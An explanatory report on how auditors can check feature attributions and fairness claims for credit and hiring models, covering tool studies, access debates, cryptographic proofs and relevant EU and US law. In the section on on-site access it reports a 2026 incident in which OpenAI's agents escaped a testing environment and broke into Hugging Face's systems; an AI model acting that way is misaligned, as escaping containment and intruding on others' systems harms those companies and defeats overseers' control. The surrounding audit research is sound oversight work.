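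Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers measured fidelity in two ways. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely resembled the rejected one on the four named features. If the model accepted that neighbour, something other than those features must have mattered. In the change test, they moved the four features in a favourable direction and checked whether the model now approved the applicant. A good set of reasons leads to few accepted neighbours and many new approvals. The average results were:

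| How the four features were chosen | Accepted neighbours, 652 features | New approvals, 652 features | Accepted neighbours, logistic regression | New approvals, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the larger models, the SHAP versions clearly did better than random choices, while LIME did only slightly better. On the logistic regression, LIME did better in the change test and SHAP did better in the neighbour test, so which of these two well-known methods did better depended on the model and the test.

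Part of LIME's poor result may come from how the software sorted the scores. Some tools ranked features by absolute size, so a feature that helped the applicant can appear as a reason for refusing her. Suppose her missed payments raise her predicted risk by 8 points and her long credit history lowers it by 10. Sorting by absolute size makes her credit history the main reason given for the refusal. Two of the three LIME versions and two of the six SHAP versions sorted scores this way. Judging by the averages, those two SHAP versions had accepted neighbours in roughly 20% of cases on the larger models, against 4% for the other SHAP versions. An auditor should check this setting before drawing conclusions about the method.

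The change test also shows that four reasons can explain little. On the larger models, even the best version led to approval for only 15% of rejected applicants, so an applicant who improved only the four things on her list would usually be rejected again. Changing four features often has a small effect because there are 652, many of them correlated, and the rest stay the same.

### Agreement between the tools

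To measure consistency, the researchers counted how many of the four reasons two tools had in common for the same applicant and model. On the logistic regression, two versions that used the largest positive SHAP values shared 2.4 reasons on average, and two LIME versions shared 1.1. On the larger models they agreed less. The researchers then counted reasons as the same if they fell into the same broader category:

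| Pairs of tools, larger models | Same feature | Same type of information (14 categories) | Same type of loan (4 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 1.8 of 4 | 2.3 of 4 | 3.1 of 4 |
| LIME | 0.3 of 4 | 1.5 of 4 | 2.4 of 4 |

Blattner and colleagues say that accounting for broader categories and correlations resolves most of the disagreement among the better tools. In these figures, that holds only for the four loan categories; with 14 categories, about a fifth of the disagreement disappears. Broad categories also increase agreement by chance, which probably explains part of LIME's improvement. When two explanations both mention "credit cards", one may refer to a missed payment and the other to an unused credit limit, and the applicant would need to respond to each quite differently.

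The same kind of tool also gave different reasons for different models. With versions based on the largest positive SHAP values, about 30% of the reasons were the same for the two larger models, even though the models predicted defaults almost equally well. The difference is not a flaw in the tools if the models rely on different features, but it means a lender cannot reuse explanations from one model for another.

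### When companies explained their own models

Four companies also supplied their own credit models, trained on the same data, and so acted as system vendors. The published comparison covers five such models. Improving the features the companies named led to approval for between 11% and 38% of rejected applicants. The 38% is higher than any result on the researchers' larger models, but the comparison is uneven because the companies' models differed in design and number of features.

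The researchers also checked whether changing the named features had more effect than changing other features closely correlated with them. They could not do this for one of the five models, because the company had constructed new features for which they could not find close correlates. An outside examiner could face the same obstacle with any proprietary system. For three of the models, the two highest-ranked reasons had more effect than the next two only about half the time, roughly what a random order would achieve. The order of reasons in a vendor's explanation may therefore mean little, even when the list as a whole is useful.

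### Finding a disparity's causes and reducing it

The companies also named ten features that contributed most to the difference between racial groups. The better tools considered both how strongly a feature was associated with group membership and how much it affected the model's output. Tools that considered only the association did badly. Tools that removed one feature at a time also did badly, as expected from the earlier examples with interchangeable features. The better tools often agreed on at least five of the ten features.

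Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a workshop paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report that dropping the features that companies had blamed for the disparity barely improved fairness and often made predictions much less accurate. Automated methods, which search through many alternative models or include the disparity in the training objective, produced smaller disparities with less loss of accuracy. The researchers had built one of these methods themselves, so this part of the comparison was not wholly independent of the products under test.

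FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) suggests that the automated methods did better because they consider more features. If dozens of features carry similar information about an applicant's finances, a retrained model can use the others in place of the few that a lender removes. Removing the largest contributor can therefore fail to fix the problem, even when the attribution identifies that feature correctly.

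### How much weight the study can bear

The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the project. JPMorgan Chase is a large lender with an interest in whether regulators accept complex credit models. The vendors agreed to take part, chose which tasks to complete, and in some cases did work they did not normally offer to customers. Their results may therefore reflect the efforts of specialist staff as well as the software.

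The report also does not name the company behind each result, and its labels change between sections so that readers cannot follow one company through the study. This condition protected the companies' methods, but an auditor who receives an explanation from one of these seven tools cannot look up how well that tool did.

The task had other limits. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names, so companies could not fully use their knowledge of lending. Nobody tested how lenders translate features such as "change in card balance over 24 months" into the reasons an applicant reads. The researchers also say that without known true reasons, they can rank tools against one another and against random choices but cannot measure any tool's accuracy. A tool might pass the neighbour test by naming strong general signs of risk without identifying what mattered most for a particular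 person.

The data are old, and the software has changed since. The methodological result should last longest. An evaluator can give several vendors the same models and applicants and find large differences in quality without knowing the right answers in advance. The Bank of England staff experiment complements this approach by using artificial data with known coefficients.

### How practitioners use the tools

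Even an accurate chart doesn't help much if the user misreads it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools and surveyed another 197. The two tools were SHAP and a model designed to be readable, from InterpretML, the family of software behind Microsoft's dashboard. The researchers found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. These participants were closer to the intended users than most regulators or loan applicants would be.

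Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Most of the organisations used explanations to help their own engineers debug models, not to inform the people the models affected. An engineer who misreads a chart can run another test on the model, but an outsider who sees the chart in a report usually cannot. The Krishna interviews described earlier suggest that even engineers often lack a principled way to choose between conflicting charts.

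Vendors' export features make it easy to pass results on to others. Microsoft's dashboard produces a PDF scorecard that customers can attach to compliance reports or share with colleagues "to build trust and get their approval". The customer decides what goes into the scorecard, so someone who reads only the PDF will not see any groups or less favorable charts that the customer left out.

### Repeating an audit after a tool closes

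Google and AWS are winding down two of the best-known services. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026, will shut it down on 16 March 2027, and suggests SHAP and LIME as open-source alternatives. AWS is keeping Clarify available to existing customers but plans no new features. It directs other customers to SHAP, to bias-metric formulas they can program themselves, and to separate Amazon services for evaluating language models.

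The disparity calculation from an old audit is easy to repeat. Anyone with the counts of 60 in 100 and 42 in 100 will get a ratio of 0.70 in any software. Metrics based on errors also need the true outcomes, but their formulas are public.

Repeating the attributions is harder because an auditor needs the same version of the model, the applicants' data in the same encoding, and the same baseline or reference data. If the method relies on random samples, she also needs the number of samples and the seed. Changing only the reference can greatly change the attributions, as the earlier comparison of baselines showed.

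AWS advises customers who need records for regulators or auditors to keep Clarify's old outputs, including its bias reports, the SHAP values for individual predictions and the charts. Other customers may delete them. The outputs prove what a customer reported at the time, but nobody can recalculate those results unless the customer also kept the model, the data and the settings.

The replacement for a Google audit may use a different method. If the original audit used Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values can differ from its results on the same model with the same baseline, as they did for the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂). A changed attribution could then come from the new method, the new settings or a change in the model. A lender that still has access to Vertex can separate these causes by running the old and new tools on the same model and applicants before March 2027 and saving both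 sets of results, since the comparison will be impossible after the shutdown.

Clarify is closed to new customers, so a lender that already uses it can repeat its old analysis, but an auditor without an existing account cannot. She must either ask the lender to run it or rebuild the calculation with the SHAP library. Rebuilding lets her inspect the code and keep a copy of the exact version. It also lets her test the lender's records. If she has the model, the reference data and the settings but cannot come close to the saved values, something in the records is missing or wrong.

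IBM's two libraries are less exposed to this kind of closure because anyone can keep a copy of open-source code, and IBM transferred both to a Linux Foundation project in 2020. Microsoft's dashboard also builds on open-source packages, including InterpretML and Fairlearn. However, copies of the code do not preserve the customer's choices. An auditor of a dashboard also needs the customer's original imitation model, because a newly trained one may divide the credit differently between features such as postcode and branch.

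## What an external auditor needs in order to rely on an explanation

Anyone who rebuilds an old SHAP chart needs the model, the data and the settings behind it. An auditor who receives a new chart needs the same things, as well as evidence that they are the real ones. Suppose a lender reports that postcode changed the scores of last year's refused applicants by only 0.1 points on average. That figure depends on six things, and the lender may control all of them:

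| Link in the chain | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | The chart describes an old version or an imitation | Compare the supplied model with the live system on real and altered applications |
| Data | The records leave people out or differ from what applicants submitted | Compare a random sample of records with the applicants' own copies |
| Baseline | The lender picks a reference that gives postcode a score near zero | Set the rule for choosing baselines before seeing any attributions |
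| Code | The software contains an error or uses a different method from the one on the label | Recompute the attributions with independent software |
| Settings | The lender tries many seeds or kernel widths and reports the most convenient result | Fix the settings in advance and let the auditor choose the seed |
| Selection of cases | The lender hands over only harmless charts | Draw cases at random from a complete list of decisions |

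The model is the hardest link to check. An auditor can collect decision letters from applicants, run the supplied model on their applications and compare the results. If the lender used another model whose results differ for one applicant in a hundred, a random sample of 300 letters has a 95% chance of including a mismatch. But a perfect match does not prove that the models are the same. In an earlier example, a model that used postcode and an imitation that used branch produced matching scores for every real applicant. The auditor therefore also needs to send altered applications, such as ones with a new postcode, to both the live system and the supplied copy.

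When auditors build a stand-in model from a system's observed behaviour, an explanation of the stand-in may not hold for the system itself. *Rule of Thumb* revisits an investigation of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organisation The Markup, using several stand-ins that were about equally accurate. The SHAP values varied with the choice of stand-in, so they are weak evidence of what Amazon's own system relied on.

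The selection of cases matters even when every chart is correct. Suppose postcode has a large attribution for 50 of 1,000 refused applicants. The lender could hand over 50 charts that include none of these people, whereas a random sample of 50 would have a 93% chance of including at least one. The auditor can check that the lender's list of decisions is complete by looking up applicants whose letters she already has.

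### Explanations from an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get, whereas a lender explaining a refusal to an applicant who might sue would prefer one that the applicant cannot contest. The lender can do this without lying, by choosing among methods and settings that give different attributions.

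Research has shown that a developer can make explanations hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) proposes a way to detect this. An auditor should therefore treat any explanation from the audited party as a claim to check, even if she has no reason to suspect that party.

An auditor can check explanations by comparing those given to many applicants with the decisions they received, but this fails when each explanation applies to a very small region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that if an explanation's region contains only a fraction λ of the population, the number of people the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They illustrate the problem with artificial data in which each person is a point on one of three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer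 from the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, either a linear explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region, or its region contains at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 30 features, that limit is one person in 69 trillion. Real data may be less extreme, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that when a model has many features, only an auditor with more access to the model can check such explanations.

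Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can test the model's decisions directly usually has little need for the explanation. XAudit finds, however, that truthful explanations can reduce the number of tests even such an auditor has to run.

### XAudit

In XAudit, an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model is sensitive to one feature, such as postcode. She sends the lender an application and receives a decision and an explanation. She then either sends another application or stops and answers yes or no.

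If more than a fraction ε of pairs are responsive, meaning that changing only the postcode changes the decision, she must answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If no pair is responsive, she must always answer no. Yadav and colleagues compare types of explanation by the number of queries she needs in the worst case:

| Model | Explanation | Order of the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | (1/ε) log(1/δ) |
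| Linear classifier with *d* features | None | *d* log(1/ε) |
| Linear classifier with *d* features | Anchor | *d* log(1/ε) |
| Linear classifier with *d* features | Nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | Number of nodes in the tree |

An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 55 and debts below 5", chosen so that nearly all applicants who meet it get the same decision. In the worst case, an anchor covers only applicants whose decisions the auditor could already have worked out, so it saves no queries. Yadav and colleagues also simulated more typical anchors by drawing a box of fixed size around each application. On census data, these anchors more than halved the number of queries an auditor needed to estimate a linear model's weights to the same accuracy.

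For a decision tree, the auditor looks for postcode among the tests on the path. If it is not there, she changes another input to send the application down a different branch, and repeats this until she finds postcode or runs out of branches. Yadav and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times on each of several trees, looking for sex in the census and credit data and for the type of wilderness area in the forest data. The average numbers of queries include:

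| Dataset and tree depth | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income, 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All of these trees did use the feature, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor can find a dependence. To confirm that a tree does not use a feature, she would have to explore the whole tree. A tree can also test a feature without the test ever changing a decision, if both branches lead to the same answer. An auditor who finds postcode on a path should therefore look for two applications that differ only in postcode and get different decisions.

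None of these explanations is a feature attribution. For a linear model, a truthful gradient of the score would be as useful as the counterfactual because it gives the model's weights. However, the XAudit proofs do not cover LIME or SHAP.

The proofs also assume that the audited party answers truthfully. The auditor cannot tell if all the decisions and explanations come from a different model. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the real model and answer the queries. If the decisions are real but the explanations may be false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this can take more queries than the explanations save. By their formula, the auditor needs about 18,000 samples to estimate the share of applicants for whom an anchor holds, within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, whereas about 300 random pairs can reveal a dependence that affects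 one pair in a hundred.

A counterfactual is easier to check in one respect, because a single query confirms that the altered application gets a different decision. For some types of model, though, it is computationally hard to confirm that no closer application would also get a different decision. Explanations therefore save an auditor the most work when she already has good reason to trust them. When the audited party may well be lying, Yadav and colleagues recommend testing random pairs instead of relying on anchors.

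### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also argue that outputs alone do not show which component or training decision caused a fault.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or retrain the model to bring out hidden capabilities. She can also look for evidence that the model lacks certain information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' political views. If its activations contain no information about whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against flattery than any number of test conversations. Outside-the-box access helps her trace problems to the training data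 and avoid repeating the developer's own tests.

In *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe, Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five limitations that Casper and colleagues list. She does not have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. She thinks auditors should find out whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find the cause, and that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and does not mind how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a range of discrimination tests.

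O'Neil and Casper's group are partly writing about different systems. A lending model that has run for years has plenty of historical records, while an unreleased model has none. O'Neil's method also requires more than query access, because it uses records from a system's deployment, which Casper and colleagues would class as outside-the-box information. Comparing past outcomes can miss a problem that the auditor does not think to look for, such as a penalty that applies only to debt-free applicants in certain postcodes.

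Which approach works better depends on the question:

| Audit question | Better approach |
|---|---|
| Did one group get fewer loans than another? | O'Neil's |
| Did the gap return after an update? | O'Neil's |
| What in the model or its training caused the gap? | Casper and colleagues' |
| Could the system fail badly on inputs that nobody has tried? | Casper and colleagues' |
| Did the lender calculate its Integrated Gradients scores correctly? | Casper and colleagues' |
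| Did the model under audit make the real decisions? | Neither is enough alone |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position, that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have. Such access provides direct evidence about the audited system, and the same tests still work after the developer changes the model's architecture. An auditor can also repeat a query many times, which is much harder with human recruiters. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the developer gives the auditor the same system it uses on the public.

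In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the value of access by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

On a fairness task, the networks used 4 to 100 queries to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions in small classifiers. More data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals, which supports O'Neil on this kind of question. On a second task, the networks had to detect when a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive on this task, and the early layers helped most. On a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial and additional layers mattered much less.

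Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor who cannot get access to a model's internals could sometimes negotiate for more data or computing power instead. The exact trade-offs may not carry over to a real lender, because the classifiers in the fairness test had only five inputs and used artificial data, and the researchers knew the correct answers when they trained the auditing networks.

### Access on the developer's premises

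A developer can let auditors inspect a model without handing over a copy. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms at the developer's offices, where auditors have full access but cannot take the weights away. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. An auditor in such a room could compute attributions with her own code, baseline and choice of applicants, so she would not have to rely on the lender for these.

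An auditor can work remotely through an interface that runs her programs on the model without letting her copy the weights. Alternatively, the developer can give her a mock model and mock data to write her tests on, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. In that case, she still needs a way to confirm that the developer ran the tests as written.

The terms of an auditor's visit matter as much as the visit itself. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation that followed a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. An auditor who spent a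 week at a lender's offices under similar terms would be unable to test the lender's attributions on applicants she chose herself.

### Committing to a fixed model

A lender can also keep its model secret from the public and still prove that it has not changed the model. It feeds the weights and a secret random number into a cryptographic function and publishes the output, a short string called a commitment. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender cannot find different weights that produce the same one. If the lender later gives the auditor the weights and the random number, she can recompute the string and compare it with the published one.

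The lender has to publish the commitment before it knows how the auditor will test the model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes audits in which the model's owner produces the evidence and the auditor does not have to trust the owner. The paper describes this division of work as reasonable because the owner benefits from passing the audit and usually has far more computing power. But the guarantee assumes the model is already fixed, so it does not cover an owner who changes the model after seeing the test cases.

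*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an audit in which the provider commits to a database and the auditor queries it through private information retrieval, which lets her look up entries without revealing which ones. The provider therefore cannot tailor its answers to her questions.

A commitment does not show that the lender uses the committed model to make its decisions. The auditor still has to compare the model's outputs with real decision letters, or the lender has to attach a proof to each decision.

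### Proving that an explanation is correct

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, attach such a proof to LIME explanations. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Here the secret data are the model's weights, and the process has four steps:

1. The lender commits to the weights and to LIME's settings, or makes the settings public.
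2. An applicant submits her application along with a random number.
3. The lender returns a decision, an explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

A valid proof shows that the decision and the explanation came from the committed model, and that the lender ran LIME correctly. The applicant's random number also prevents the lender from trying several seeds and keeping the most convenient result. The software adds her number to one that the lender committed to earlier and uses the sum to generate the altered applications that LIME needs, so neither side can control the outcome.

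To reduce computation, the proof checks LIME's output instead of repeating the whole calculation. LIME has to find the linear model with the smallest error, and a standard result in optimisation gives a lower limit on that error. If the error of the lender's linear model is close enough to this limit, the applicant knows that no other linear model could do much better.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues measured the cost on a server with 64 processors, using 300 altered applications per explanation:

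| | Standard LIME | LIME centred on the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check a proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of a proof | 10.4 kB | 18.3 kB |

The second version first finds a nearby applicant who gets the opposite decision, then runs LIME around that person. This avoids an empty explanation when everyone near the original applicant gets the same decision.

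At these speeds, a lender would need about 20 hours to create standard LIME proofs for 1,000 applicants, while an auditor could check them all in under two minutes. But the random forests in the test had only five or six trees, and the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, or fewer than 1,000 weights by a rough count. Even GPT-2 Small has more than 100,000 times as many. The proof software also required rounded weights, which lowered the tested networks' accuracy by about 1%.

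Researchers have proposed proofs for other kinds of evidence too. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a design for proving fair-lending metrics and cites newer systems that make proofs more efficient for larger models. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) proposes proofs for claims about how training examples influenced a model. The checker has to retrain the model, but the number of retrainings does not grow with the size of the training set.

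### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is an alternative to cryptographic proofs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how it works. A processor runs the model in a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read, and calculates a fingerprint of the code and data it loaded. The auditor sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing the number and the fingerprint. The auditor uses the number to confirm that the report is new and the fingerprint to check whether the processor loaded the approved code.

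According to *ZK-SR117*, protected hardware is currently the main way that industry proves compliance without revealing data. It requires the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer and is not yet widely available for commercial language models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google Cloud sells protected machines but does not offer this protection through the interface to its Gemini models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service.

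### What a correct computation leaves unproved

Even a perfect proof or hardware report shows only that a computer followed certain instructions. If someone entered the refused applicant's debts as 80 instead of 8, the lender could still prove that it had computed the explanation correctly from the data entered. A proof also does not show that the lender uses the committed model for applicants who do not receive proofs. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues also warn that *ExpProof* cannot rule out that a model's owner designed it to produce misleading explanations.

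A proof also does not show that the method or its settings suit the question. In the earlier example, LIME gave the refused applicant's income a coefficient of 0.002 with a kernel width of 5 and 0.24 with a width of 20. The lender could prove that it had calculated either number correctly. Even if the lender has to fix the width in advance, it can choose one that serves its interests, so the auditor or regulator should set the width before the lender computes any explanations.

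## What laws require of explanations and audits

Some laws on automated decisions entitle the affected person to a reason for the decision, and others entitle an auditor or authority to evidence about the system. A feature attribution is well suited to giving a reason because it is a short list about a single decision, while evidence about the system usually requires records of many decisions or access to the model itself. Regulators have set few rules on attribution methods, baselines or kernel widths.

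### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. The court that had to enforce this ruling asked the EU's highest court what the company must disclose.

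In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

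A feature attribution meets only part of this standard. A faithful attribution can show which data counted in the decision, but the last point requires a counterfactual, which the lender has to find separately by rerunning its model on changed data. The Court wrote that this information "could" be appropriate, so a company may be able to comply in another way, but providing only a list of attributions would be risky.

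The words "actually applied" also matter. Microsoft's dashboard explains a second model that imitates the customer's. The imitation may rely on an applicant's branch when the customer's model relies on her postcode. A lender that passed on such an explanation would be describing a procedure it did not apply.

Companies often object that an explanation would expose trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. An authority that receives the formula can check the company's explanation against it.

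### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a similar right to an explanation from the deployer, such as the bank that used a scoring system. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the deployer based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

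Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, an annotated copy of the text. A regulation amending the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but it did not address Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, explains that provisions the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

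The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The text supports two readings of whether Article 86 covers any system before that date. A bank could argue that it doesn't, because no system counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

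Another amended provision could exclude older systems for much longer. If a bank put its scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's rules for operators of high-risk systems will apply to it only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. If routine retraining does not count as a significant change in design, the bank could keep updating an old system for years without owing applicants an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

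Where Article 86 applies, a faithful attribution could help identify the main elements of a decision. It would not describe the system's role, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the score or the software refused the applicant automatically. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the deployer answers applicants' requests, using information that the system's provider supplies in the instructions for use. The duty to supply those instructions is postponed until December 2027, so in the meantime a bank that buys a scoring system should secure this information by contract.

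### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before SHAP existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires notice from anyone who acts against a person because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers.

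The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how the duty applies to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex models. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a box on the bureau's sample form is enough only if the box gives a specific and principal reason for the refusal.

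The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit warning about post-hoc methods, but the reasons lenders give must still be accurate, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B rather than the circulars.

The official commentary to Regulation B is more useful for judging an attribution than either circular was. The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. CDIA, a trade association for consumer reporting companies, reproduces a passage that requires lenders to give the actual reasons "even if the relationship of that factor to predicting creditworthiness may not be clear".

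An attribution can satisfy these rules if it is faithful to the lender's scoring model, but some common settings would violate them. Conditional Shapley values can give a large score to a feature the model never uses, so a lender could cite a factor it did not score. Software that ranks features by the absolute size of their attributions can list one that counted in the applicant's favour, as some tools did in the FinRegLab study.

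The commentary also lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it hurt the applicant. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A notice based on attributions can therefore comply with American law and still omit what the EU court suggested including, which is how different data would have changed the decision.

### One refusal and two lists of reasons

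The commentary accepts more than one method for choosing reasons from a scoring system, and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons for the refusal. The two averages are different baselines, and they can lead to different reasons for the same refusal.

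Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 100. An applicant scores 80:

| Factor | Her points | Average of barely approved | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 42 | −12 | 27 | +3 |
| Debts | 20 | 21 | −1 | 27 | −7 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 16 | −4 | 22 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 18 | 21 | −3 | 14 | +4 |
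| Total | 80 | 100 | −20 | 90 | −10 |

Since the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the differences are also the interventional Shapley values relative to each group. If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces "income" and "length of credit history", and the second produces "length of credit history" and "debts". Her income is the main reason for the refusal in the first comparison but counts in her favour in the second. Both lists are correct, and each comes from a method in the commentary.

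The applicant may want to know what would have got her the loan. Suppose the lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income, up to 50 points, and at most 25 points for credit history. She earns $30,000, and an income of $50,000 would bring her to exactly 100 points, while the longest possible credit history would bring her only to 93. The first list happens to start with a factor that could have changed the decision, but neither list includes the $50,000 figure. "We would have approved you with an income of $50,000" is a better answer to her question, and an examiner could check it with one query.

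A supervisor who reviews such notices should ask which comparison group the lender used and whether it used the same one for every applicant. A lender that picks the group separately for each applicant could avoid giving any reason that invites complaints.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool. *Null Compliance* describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

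The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how often it gives them above-median scores. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the law requires measuring only this kind of bias, and only for these groups. The audit could miss a tool that rejected every applicant over 50, because it does not cover age.

No feature attribution would satisfy the law, because the law requires selection rates and an attribution for one candidate contains none. The law neither requires the employer to explain any decision nor guarantees the auditor access to the model. The auditor can do the required calculation from a table of candidates, their groups and their results, which the employer or the tool's vendor supplies. She cannot tell whether the table leaves anyone out unless she checks it against candidates' own applications.

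Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if she has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, she also may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. However, the company under audit can choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

Compliance has been hard to measure. For *Null Compliance*, researchers and students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Employers without these documents had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description, so when one publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it decided its tool was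 not covered or ignored the law.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, and that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations.

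DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. His office's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Candidates often do not know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The 17 instances are only potential violations, but the gap between 17 and one suggests that the department missed problems other officials could find.

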